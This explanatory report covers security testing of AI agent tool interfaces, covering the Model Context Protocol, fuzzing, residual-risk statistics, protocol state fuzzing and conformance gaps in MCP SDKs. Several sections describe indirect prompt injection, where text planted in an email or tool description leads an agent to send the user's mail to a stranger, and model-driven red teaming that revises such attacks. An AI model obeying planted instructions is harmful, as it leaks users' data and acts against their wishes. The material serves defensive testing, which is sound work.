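# Fuzzing and model-driven red teaming for testing the tool interfaces of AI agents

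## Agent tool interfaces and the two ways of testing them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions as well as answer questions. It acts by calling tools, which are software functions that read files, send mail, query databases or run code. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and typed arguments. Because tools work on real mailboxes and disks, a mistake can do far more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat window. Security testers examine this interface with two different methods. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and automatically checks each run for failure. Model-driven red teaming uses a language model to write, try and revise attacks on another AI system. Following a single request through an agent shows what each method can reach.

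### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the invoice that the garage emailed last week and save it to the user's Invoices folder. The agent has tools for searching, reading and sending mail, and one for saving an attachment to disk.

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. The orchestrator is the program that passes tool descriptions to the model and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Here it gives the model the user's sentence along with the name, description and argument list of every tool. The model writes back a structured call, naming the search tool and filling in a sender and a range of dates. The orchestrator recognises the call by its format, parses it and runs the search. It then adds the matching messages to the model's input, and the model writes a call to read one of them, and after that a call to save the attachment. The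 loop ends when the model writes an ordinary sentence to the user instead of another call.

By that point the model's input contains the user's request, the tool descriptions and the body of an outside email, all as text. The model wrote the arguments of the save call after reading that email. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) showed on six orchestration frameworks that an attacker who can influence the model's input can choose both the tool and its arguments. They conclude that a tool should treat every argument as untrusted, even when the call is correctly formed.

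### The Model Context Protocol in late 2026

Most research on agent tool interfaces concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Agents use it to discover and call tools, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes it as the de facto standard for doing so in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the MCP project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next one.

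Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the application that contains the orchestrator, such as a mail assistant or a coding program. A server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates one client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and servers receive only the information they need. This protects privacy, but a mail server asked to send a message generally cannot check whether the user wanted it sent.

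The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention by which one program calls a function in another through small structured texts. A request has an identifier, a method and parameters; the response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. Two methods matter most here. With `tools/list` the client asks which tools the server has, and with `tools/call` it asks the server to run one. The call that saves the invoice might look like this:

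```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "save_attachment",
    "arguments": { "message_id": "m-2291", "folder": "Invoices" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Each entry in the tool list includes a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments and their types. For this tool, the schema would list `message_id` and `folder` as required strings.

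The two entries in the `_meta` block became compulsory with the July version. In earlier versions, client and server began with a handshake to agree on a version and on their capabilities, then kept a session open. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that the handshake and the session had been removed. Every request now carries its own version and capabilities, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject any request that lacks them and return a fixed error code. Readers judging a test report therefore need to know which version the testers used. Several studies from 2026, including Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), still describe the older session, and a test suite built around the handshake tests rules that no longer apply to a server on the current version.

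The specification also covers security. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and check results before passing them to the model. It is up to programmers to implement these measures because, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server that met none of the four server requirements could still exchange valid messages.

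Authorization is optional in the protocol, and nobody verifies the names that clients and servers report for themselves. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the protocol forces a tool's description to match its code. The NSA, writing two months before the July version, added that after a user approves a server, its operator can often change what the server does without new approval.

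### Three places where security can fail

Message handling is the earliest point of failure. Before any tool runs, software has to parse the JSON-RPC message and decide whether to accept it, and most developers leave this to a shared library. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MCPGuard* that the official Python library they tested accepted 1001 in a preference field that the specification limits to numbers between 0 and 1. That error is minor, but similarly lax checking matters more in a field that should hold a web address, because other code may later open the malformed address. A well-formed message can also be invalid in context, for instance when a server sends a kind of request that the client never declared it could handle.

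Whether such a fault counts as a vulnerability depends partly on how the client and server connect. When a client launches a server as a local process, each can already seriously harm the other, so Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats a crash or hang that one causes in the other as an ordinary bug. The policy does cover the fault if an attacker can reach the same library code over a network.

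A message can also pass every check and reach a tool whose own code is faulty. If `save_attachment` is described as writing only inside the user's document folder, but the programmer forgot to enforce this, some values of `folder` will lead outside it. These values are strings, as the schema requires, so the call is valid, and the tool writes the file and reports success without crashing. This is a contract violation, meaning that the tool has accepted or done something its documentation rules out. Schemas offer little protection because a file path, a web address and a database query can all have the type "string" but need different checks.

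A fault can also lie in the agent's decision to make the call. Suppose the garage's email contains, besides the invoice, a passage that an attacker wrote for the agent to read, and the agent responds by sending some of the user's mail to a stranger. The call is valid and the send tool works as described, so an engineer who inspects the tool will find nothing to repair. The fault is that the agent sent mail the user never wanted sent. Such text can also reach the agent through tool descriptions. Padilla stresses that agents read these as trusted context too, so a malicious server can influence an agent through the list of tools it offers.

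An attack may pass through more than one of these places, as when planted text leads an agent to give a dangerous value to a badly written tool. The division still helps testers because the standard of correct behaviour has a different source in each place. The standard for messages is a published specification, much of it machine-readable. The standard for tool code is mostly a few sentences of documentation, and the standard for the agent's decision is what the user wanted, which often nobody has written down.

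### Fuzzing and the oracle

Fuzzing began on a stormy night, when a researcher at the University of Wisconsin was working over a telephone line and noise added stray characters to his commands. He and his colleagues were surprised that these characters crashed basic programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this deliberately. They wrote a program called fuzz to produce streams of random characters, then fed its output to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. On each version they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. The study appeared in a journal in 1990, and the technique is still called fuzzing.

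Random fuzzing of this kind is easy to run and requires no knowledge of the target, but it would rarely reach the tools behind an MCP server. A random string is almost never valid JSON, so the parser would reject nearly every test.

Grammar-based fuzzing builds inputs from a formal description of the valid format. For MCP tools, much of that description already exists, because `tools/list` returns a schema for every tool. A fuzzer can use the schema to produce calls with a single error, such as a missing `folder` or a number for `message_id`, which test message handling. It can also produce valid calls with unusual values, which reach the tool's code.

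In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach code no earlier input reached and makes new variations of them. Over many rounds, this reaches branches that blind generation would probably miss. The tester must be able to observe the program as it runs, which is usually impossible with someone else's remote server. Coverage guidance can also be combined with other forms of fuzzing. The fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues built, for example, uses coverage to guide how it varies arguments while keeping every call valid under the tool's schema.

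Every fuzzer needs an oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a test run counts as a failure. Miller and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the utility crashed or hung, and as a success otherwise, whatever the utility had printed. They called this "a coarse notion of correctness", but it has the advantage that a crash is hard to dispute.

For agent tools, the crash rule both flags correct behavior and misses real failures. An error message is often the right outcome. Under the MCP specification, a server should answer a malformed request with a protocol error, and a tool that rejects a bad value should say so in its result. An oracle that counted these replies as failures would raise many false alarms. The crash rule also passes a tool that writes outside its permitted folder, because the tool returns normally. To catch that violation, someone has to turn the documented promise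 into an automated check, for example by recording every file the tool opens and comparing the paths with the permitted folder. A fuzzer can detect only the violations for which such a check exists, however many inputs it generates.

### Model-driven red teaming and indirect prompt injection

In security work, red teaming means having people attack their own side's system. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used a language model as the attacker. It wrote test questions for a chatbot, and a second program, trained to recognise offensive text, graded the replies. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have collected by hand in a reasonable time.

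*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) examined language-model applications that can fetch outside material and call other software, rather than only produce text. It described an attack that the researchers named indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent then acts for the attacker, who doesn't need access to the conversation. The researchers demonstrated the attack on applications they had built for the purpose and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

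Model-driven red teaming of a tool-using agent combines these two lines of work. The tester sets a goal that the agent should never carry out, such as sending mail from the user's inbox to an outside address. An attacking model writes text that the agent will read while working on an ordinary task, and an oracle checks whether the goal was achieved. The attacking model receives the outcome and revises its text. These are semantic attacks, which depend on how a model interprets text, whereas a fuzzer's malformed message exploits a flaw in a parser.

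The oracle can be simpler here than it was for the chatbot, because a program can check the outbox to see whether the mail was sent, while deciding whether a reply is offensive takes judgement. Failures are harder to reproduce than in fuzzing. A fuzzer's failing input will normally fail again (the original fuzz program already had a setting to reproduce its random streams), but an agent may fall for a text once and ignore it the next time. Red teamers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This rate depends on the attacking model and the number of tries as well as on the agent.

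Neither method can try every possible input, so both produce evidence about a system, not proof. Testers who have fuzzed `save_attachment` for a week might report that no generated call made it write outside the permitted folder. That result is almost no evidence about whether a stranger's email can get the agent to give away the user's mail. Red teamers who tried and failed to cause such a leak have learned something about the agent's resistance to one attacker, but very little about the tool's code, much of which their attempts may never have run. Before choosing a test or accepting its results, the reader has to decide which claim about the system needs support and whether that kind of test can provide it.

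## What a test run without failures proves

A test run without failures proves a claim only if the tester tried every input the claim covers. Otherwise, it supports a statement about the probability of failure, and the strength of that statement depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

### When testing can be exhaustive

Some parts of a tool interface are small enough to test completely. For example, a mail-search tool might have six arguments, such as read status and sort order, that each accept four values. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 possible calls, and a program can usually try them all in minutes.

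If each call is slow or costs money, the tester can cover every pair of values instead. Any two arguments have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and each test contains only one of those pairs, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. The same tests also cover pairs from the other arguments, which keeps the total small. Sixteen tests can cover every pair for at most five four-valued arguments, so this tool would need a few more tests.

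Pairwise testing assumes that few failures require three or more particular values at once. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checked this in 2004 against failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single value or a pair of values triggered most of the failures, and none required more than six. Testers who need to catch the rarer cases can cover combinations of three or more values. For the mail-search tool, covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, and covering every combination of six takes all 4,096 possible calls.

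Free text has far too many possible values for this approach. A string of 20 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, has 95²⁰ or about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible values. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source programs, was generating some 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme described it in *STADS* (2018). At that rate, it would need about 10²⁴ years to try every such string. The `folder` argument of `save_attachment`, the tool that saves the garage's invoice, is a string of this kind, and the body of an email is much longer.

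In bounded-exhaustive testing, the tester sets a size limit and tries every input up to it. For `folder`, the tester might define five kinds of path component and try every path of one to four components, which makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 tests. The reasoning is that a fault that appears on large inputs usually appears on some small input too. If no test fails, the tester knows that those 780 paths work on a disk in the state it was in during the test, but can only make an informed guess about longer paths.

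An agent's decisions cannot be enumerated even in this limited way, because its responses vary and one trial does not settle even one input.

### The statistics of a clean run

When there are too many inputs to list, the tester has to sample them. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large n, the bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one run in twenty of this length would pass every trial.

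Even at a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed eventually. With 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

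The last column shows the worst case consistent with the data; the true failure rate may be zero. To limit that worst case to a 1% chance of a successful attack in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A fuzzer that runs 1,500 inputs a second finishes them in under four minutes. An agent that takes a minute per task would need about seven months, unless the tester runs many copies at once.

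These bounds fail if the trials are not independent. A red team might report 3,000 clean trials that consist of 30 attack texts, each run 100 times. The sample is then only 30 texts, so up to about 10% of texts from the same source might still work reliably.

The bounds also cover only failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle catches half of all failures, the bound after 3,000 clean trials doubles to 0.2%.

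### Fuzzing as species discovery

The rule of three uses only the length of a clean run, but a fuzzer usually records much more. Böhme borrowed methods from ecology to use that information. An ecologist who nets insects and finds many species only once can expect that many other species remain uncaught. In Böhme's framework, each test input is a captured insect, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as its path through the program's code.

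If f₁ behaviours occurred exactly once in n inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about f₁/n. This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. To see why it works, suppose that any one of the n inputs had come last. It would have shown a new behaviour only if no other input had triggered that behaviour, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs.

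Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 calls to `save_attachment` and records which path each takes through the code. Of these, 938 take the ordinary saving path, 40 take the path where the tool rejects the folder, and 14 take the path where the message is missing. Two retry after a disk error, and the other six each take a path that no other call takes. So f₁/n is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, and the tester can expect a new path about once in every 170 calls. If none of the calls failed, and any failure would show up as a new behaviour, then 0.6% is also an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next call fails, which Böhme calls the residual risk.

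For the same run, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.3%. Its ceiling is lower than f₁/n whenever f₁ is greater than three. Unlike the rule of three, f₁/n measures whether the run is still turning up new behaviour, which helps a tester decide when to stop. It also points to the odd cases a person should inspect if the oracle might have missed something.

Böhme tried the method on an image-processing library, using the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL with an added check for memory errors. After 12 hours AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million, or about one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of paths seen exactly once had fallen to 95, and the expected wait for a new path had grown to 15 minutes. AFL ran for a week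 and found no crash.

Such a figure covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so a fuzzer that makes only valid calls provides no estimate for malformed ones. Like the rule of three, it also depends on the oracle. Böhme assumes that the same input always triggers the same behaviour, which isn't true of an agent unless the tester treats the model's random choices as part of the input.

Neither statistic shows whether the oracle works. A tester can check this with mutation analysis, which means planting small faults in the program and counting how many the tests miss. For example, the tester might delete the check on `folder` in `save_attachment`. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss this fault, which would show the tester that the oracle is too weak. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of missed faults is the best available measure of the defects that remain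 after fuzzing. This assumes that tests that catch small planted faults will also catch larger real ones. The number can be used to rank test campaigns, but it doesn't give the probability that the next input will fail.

### The cost of the next bug

If the residual risk is still too high, testers can run the fuzzer on more machines, but Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that this soon becomes expensive. They gathered more than four CPU-years of data from almost 300 open-source programs, using AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. Finding additional bugs in the same time is much harder, and each new one might require doubling the number of machines again.

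This happens because some bugs are far rarer than others. If one input in a million triggers a bug, the fuzzer needs about a million inputs to find it. If each further bug is ten times rarer than the last, finding it takes about ten times as many inputs. Böhme and Falk rescaled the timings of their recorded runs instead of running thousands of machines, and they assumed that machines could share discoveries without overhead. Finding extra bugs would therefore take even more computing in practice.

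A large clean run gives real protection against attackers who use the same fuzzer in the same way. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs they reveal. They estimate that an attacker with five million machines and the same fuzzing setup would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug within a month.

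### Corrections for coverage guidance

The f₁/n estimate assumes that each behaviour keeps the same probability throughout the run. Coverage-guided fuzzers change these probabilities, because each input they keep for reaching new code makes nearby code easier to reach. Inputs from before such a discovery had little chance of reaching the new area but still count towards n, which can make the estimate too low.

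Böhme's own experiment showed the effect. Shortly before the six-hour mark, AFL seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths, and then it suddenly found many more. After a day, a related estimate was that AFL had already found about 98% of the paths, which implies a total of roughly 5,200, but by the end of the week it had found 5,392. Böhme expected the distortion to fade, because a fuzzer that finds nothing new ends up varying the same stored inputs at random.

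Later work showed that the distortion can be severe. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk when coverage guidance is on, which encourages testers to stop too early. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) corrects for the guidance by simulating campaigns without it.

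The estimate can also be far too high. If the tester counts blocks of code instead of whole paths, a single input can add many blocks that no other input has reached. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th input enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of blocks reached by only one input, f₁, jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached, which gives 3 out of 100.

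In unguided fuzzing of eight real programs, this correction cut the typical error to about a fifth. A tester might choose to stop once the chance of new coverage falls below one in a thousand. For the database engine SQLite, that happened after about six minutes. The corrected estimate reached the threshold after seven minutes, and the original estimate reached it after almost six hours.

Lee and Böhme had less success with coverage guidance switched on. An existing estimator called Reset underestimated the chance of new coverage by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Their own method did better, but its estimates were still typically about 30 times too high.

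It is also uncertain whether the distortion reliably fades. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues note in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026) that it might shrink, level off or grow again during a run. Their paper is a plan to test one proposed sign that the distortion has faded, which is that the number of program elements that have occurred exactly once equals the number that have occurred exactly twice.

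A tester can avoid the problem by turning off coverage guidance for a final phase. The fuzzer then varies a fixed set of stored inputs at random, and the rule of three applies only to the trials in that phase.

### Attackers who choose their own inputs

All these figures apply only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and an attacker can choose inputs differently. Suppose `save_attachment` misbehaves only when `folder` is one particular string of eight printable characters. A fuzzer that picks such strings at random would find it about once in 6.6 × 10¹⁵ tries. It could easily run three billion trials without a failure, and the resulting bound of one in a billion would be correct for random strings, but an attacker who had read the source code could trigger the failure on the first try.

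Böhme acknowledges this problem and compares it to surveying the world's rainforests without visiting Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Programs that read files often have similarly isolated regions, because much of their code runs only if the file starts with the right identifier.

A bound from testing carries over to an attacker who chooses inputs similarly enough to the tester. If no input is more than ten times as likely to come from the attacker as from the tester, the attacker's success rate is at most ten times the tester's failure rate, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. In the secret string example, the factor is 6.6 × 10¹⁵, which makes the bound useless. The objection is therefore correct for any attacker who knows something about the target that the test generator did not use.

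If a test runs all 4,096 possible calls to the mail-search tool without a failure, the result holds no matter which call an attacker picks. A failure-free sample of realistic requests supports a claim about accidental failures in ordinary use, as long as that use doesn't change much.

Red teamers can also account for an attacker's adaptation by letting the attacking model revise its texts freely and counting each whole campaign as one trial. If they run 30 independent campaigns of 1,000 tries each and none succeeds, the chance that another campaign of the same kind succeeds is at most about 10%. Tries within a campaign build on one another, so it would be wrong to treat all 30,000 as independent and infer a success rate below 0.01% per try. The 10% limit applies only to that attacking model with 1,000 tries per campaign, and a stronger model could succeed more often.

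### Forecasting rare model behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent of residual-risk estimation for language models. The method is meant to predict, from a small test without failures, how a model will behave over many more queries. It relies on the fact that a query that produced a safe reply once may still have a small chance of producing an unsafe one.

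The researchers estimate this chance, p, for each test query, either by sampling many replies or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular unsafe reply. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. These scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1/n predicts the score of the riskiest query among n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, justifies this extrapolation. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the same theory to estimate the risk that a longer fuzzing run will reveal a larger discrepancy than any so far.

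The forecasts were useful but rough. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests, they underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average queries.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. For example, if 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of an unsafe reply, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 63%. This is why some red teamers report success at N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds.

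The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It depends heavily on the ten highest scores, so an unlucky test set can distort the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for up to about a thousandfold increase in queries, using Claude models from 2024. The models answered questions or chose between two options but did not call tools.

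To apply the method to the mail agent, a tester would estimate how often the agent makes the forbidden call for each planted email. The forecast would then cover many more emails from the same source, but not an attacker who studies the agent and writes something new.

An alternative is to search directly for the worst input. Jones and colleagues point out that this may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place.

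### What official guidance asks testers to report

The MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, is still in beta. It includes malicious tools, command injection and prompt injection through content that the model reads. The list can help testers decide what to test, but it doesn't specify how they should report a clean result.

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers risks and mitigations for AI agents. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its list for language-model applications and an Agent Control Standard for enforcing limits while an agent runs. In the same announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, advised organisations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled. His advice is consistent with the statistics, because sampling alone never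 brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero.

NIST's guidance addresses reporting more directly, although it mainly concerns benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, introduces a draft called AI 800-2, on which the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and says that its final stage covers analysis and reporting. A companion NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty.

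This guidance only partly covers security tests of agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing and evaluations of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft. In August 2026, NIST (2026) announced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, which testers can adapt to many kinds of AI system, including agents.

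Testers of tool interfaces can still apply NIST's warnings to their own reports. For `save_attachment`, a report might state that a generator based on the schema made 3,000 independent valid calls to a named version of the tool, each starting from the same test disk. If a check of every file path found no write outside the permitted folder, the report could give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of such writes for calls from that generator. A red-team report would need to name the attacking model and give the number of independent campaigns, the number of tries in each and the number of distinct attack texts.

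## Fuzzing the protocol and its messages

A published specification defines the valid messages and the reply a server must give to many invalid ones. A fuzzer can use the specification both to generate inputs and as the oracle for checking replies, which makes the oracle stronger for message handling than for any other part of the tool interface.

### From a specification to test messages

To test the server that offers `save_attachment`, a fuzzer can start with a valid `tools/call` request and make one change at a time, because a server that rejects a message with five errors may have detected only one of them. The fuzzer might remove the identifier, replace the tool's name with a number, or request a protocol version that doesn't exist.

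For many such changes, the specification fixes the correct reply. The change log that Model Context Protocol published with the July 2026 version includes these error codes:

| Fault in the request | Error code |
|---|---|
| It names an unsupported protocol version | −32022 |
| It needs a capability that the client did not declare | −32021 |
| Its HTTP headers disagree with the message body | −32020 |
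| It asks for a resource that does not exist | −32602 |

A fuzzer that checks for these codes avoids both weaknesses of the crash rule. It treats a correct error message as a pass, and it flags a server that accepts a request it should have refused. The second check matters for requests over HTTP, which now repeat the method and tool name in their headers so that a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. The gateway relies on the server to refuse any request whose header and body disagree.

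The codes can change between versions of the protocol. Until July, the code for a missing resource was −32002, so an older test suite would fail a server that follows the current rules.

Some rules concern the order of messages, so stateful fuzzing varies the order as well as the content, using a model of which messages may follow which. The model can be very simple. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes a fuzzer for MQTT, a messaging protocol for small connected devices. The fuzzer's model contains 15 message types and the rule that every sequence starts with a connection request.

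In earlier versions of MCP, the obvious way to test message order was to call a tool before the handshake finished. The July version has no handshake, but some exchanges still take several steps. A tool that needs an answer from the user returns an interim result, and the client repeats its request with the answer attached. A server that must keep state between calls issues an identifier, and Model Context Protocol recommends that the client pass it back as an ordinary tool argument. Part of the state has therefore moved from the protocol into the tools, where each programmer decides which identifiers are valid.

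The open-source program MCP Server Fuzzer has one mode for fuzzing protocol messages and another for fuzzing tool arguments. A test report that names only the program doesn't show which of the two the tester fuzzed.

### State machines in TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a sequence of messages in which client and server agree on keys. An implementation that accepts these messages in the wrong order may exchange data without protection. In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) looked for such faults in nine implementations without first writing down the correct order.

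A learning program started with a short list of message types and a way to reset the connection. It sent sequences of these messages, recorded the replies and built a state machine, which shows the states an implementation can be in and the messages that move it from one to another. The program then searched for sequences on which the state machine and the implementation disagreed, and corrected the state machine each time it found one. The result is reliable only if the implementation has at most a chosen number of states beyond those already in the state machine, which was two in the main server tests.

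De Ruiter and Poll shortened the search by not extending sequences after the server had closed the connection. For one version of the GnuTLS library, this cut the number of checking queries from 68,578 to 4,126 and the running time from over four hours to 27 minutes. Across all the servers, learning took between a few minutes and just over eight hours.

There were new security flaws in three of the nine implementations: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the library that comes with Java. The map of the Java server had two routes to exchanging application data instead of one. On the extra route, the client never sent the message that switches on encryption, and the server accepted its data unencrypted. The client and server both kept running normally, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed the flaw.

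The specification was of limited use as an oracle because it described the order of messages in prose and left room for interpretation. All nine implementations produced different maps, so De Ruiter and Poll inspected the maps by hand and judged which oddities were dangerous. They note that their method cannot find mistakes in parsing a single message and would have missed Heartbleed, the best-known TLS bug of that period.

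Testing over the internet is also harder because the same sequence of messages may get different replies. In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) sent such sequences seven times and took the most common reply. They tried 7,337 domains but obtained only 1,304 state machines. Eleven domains had a flaw that undermined the handshake's protection against tampering, and two mishandled encryption padding in a way that attackers can exploit. A report on remote servers therefore needs to give the number of tests that never finished, or readers may take them for passes.

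### Web interfaces

The ordinary software most similar to an MCP server is a web service that other programs call over HTTP. Many of these services publish a description, in the OpenAPI format, of the requests they accept and the replies they return.

In *REST-ler*, Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018) used these descriptions to work out the order of requests. If one request returns a project's identifier and another needs one, their fuzzer sends them in that order. It fills in the remaining fields from a short list of values, keeps the sequences that the service accepts and extends them one request at a time. On GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code, it created a project and then submitted a change with an empty branch name, which caused an internal server error. Finding this bug required a valid first request and an unusual value in the second. The later paper, *RESTler*,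 reports 28 bugs in GitLab and several in each of the Microsoft cloud services tested. The services' owners confirmed and fixed them.

The 2018 version of RESTler counted only internal server errors as bugs. Atlidakis and colleagues acknowledged that this rule misses cases where a service returns private data to the wrong person with a success status. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) presents Schemathesis, a fuzzer that takes more of its rules for what counts as a bug from published standards. It can check that each reply matches the schema and that the service rejects invalid requests. It creates requests that are only slightly invalid by altering the schema and generating inputs from the altered version.

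In a comparison of eight fuzzers on sixteen open-source services, Schemathesis found between 1.4 and 4.5 times as many distinct defects on each service as the next-best fuzzer. Schemathesis's own developers ran the comparison, and part of its lead may be due to sturdier engineering, since every other fuzzer had a fatal internal error on at least a third of the services.

Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo also warn that real schemas often permit inputs the service was never meant to handle. A failed test may then reveal a mistake in the schema, and a person has to decide whether to correct the schema or the service. MCP tool schemas have the same weakness, because whoever writes the tool usually writes its schema too.

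According to *WuppieFuzz* (2025), most of the literature on fuzzing web interfaces treats the service as a black box. The tester sees replies but not the code each request reaches, so usually can't use code coverage to estimate the residual risk.

### Conformance gaps in the MCP software kits

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers use the project's official software development kits (SDKs), which are shared libraries that handle messages. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month for its main SDKs. If an SDK omits a check, every server built on it also lacks that check unless the programmer adds it.

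Sun and colleagues searched for such omissions with a tool they call MCPGuard. Two other papers use the names MCPGuard and MCP-Guard for different systems. Sun and colleagues tested version 1.26.0 of the Python kit and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript kit against the November 2025 version of the protocol.

One of their tool's two analyses compares the protocol's schema with the kit's code. It extracts every machine-readable rule about a field, such as whether the field is required or which numbers it may hold, and looks for a matching check in the kit's data definitions. The comparison is mechanical and needs no language model.

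The other analysis handles rules that exist only in prose. The tool collected 485 of them by searching the documentation for words such as "MUST". For each rule, it finds the functions in the kit that mention the relevant terms, then asks GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits the required check. If at least two answers are yes, the tool records a candidate violation. For about 30% of the rules, the tool found no relevant code and gave no verdict.

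A dynamic check then tests the candidates from both analyses. For a schema rule, the tool builds a message that breaks the rule and passes it to the real kit. If the kit accepts the message, that confirms the gap. For a prose rule, the tool reads the surrounding code and, where it can, runs a client and server through the forbidden exchange. In one case, GPT-5.5 flagged a function that never checked whether the handshake was complete, but the run showed that another layer of the kit had already rejected the request.

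The dynamic check confirmed 27 of the 44 candidates from the schema comparison but only 5 of the 39 from the language model. Without that check, about seven in eight of the model's reports would have been unsupported.

Of the 32 confirmed gaps, 13 were in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Seven requirements were missing from both, leaving 25 distinct requirements. Most of the schema gaps involved formats, as when a kit accepted any string in a field reserved for a web address. In another kind of gap, the kit filled in a default value for a missing required field, which hid the sender's mistake from the application. Each confirmed gap is a broken rule, but not necessarily a vulnerability. The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings that Sun and colleagues reported, and the researchers are withholding details until the developers have fixed the faults.

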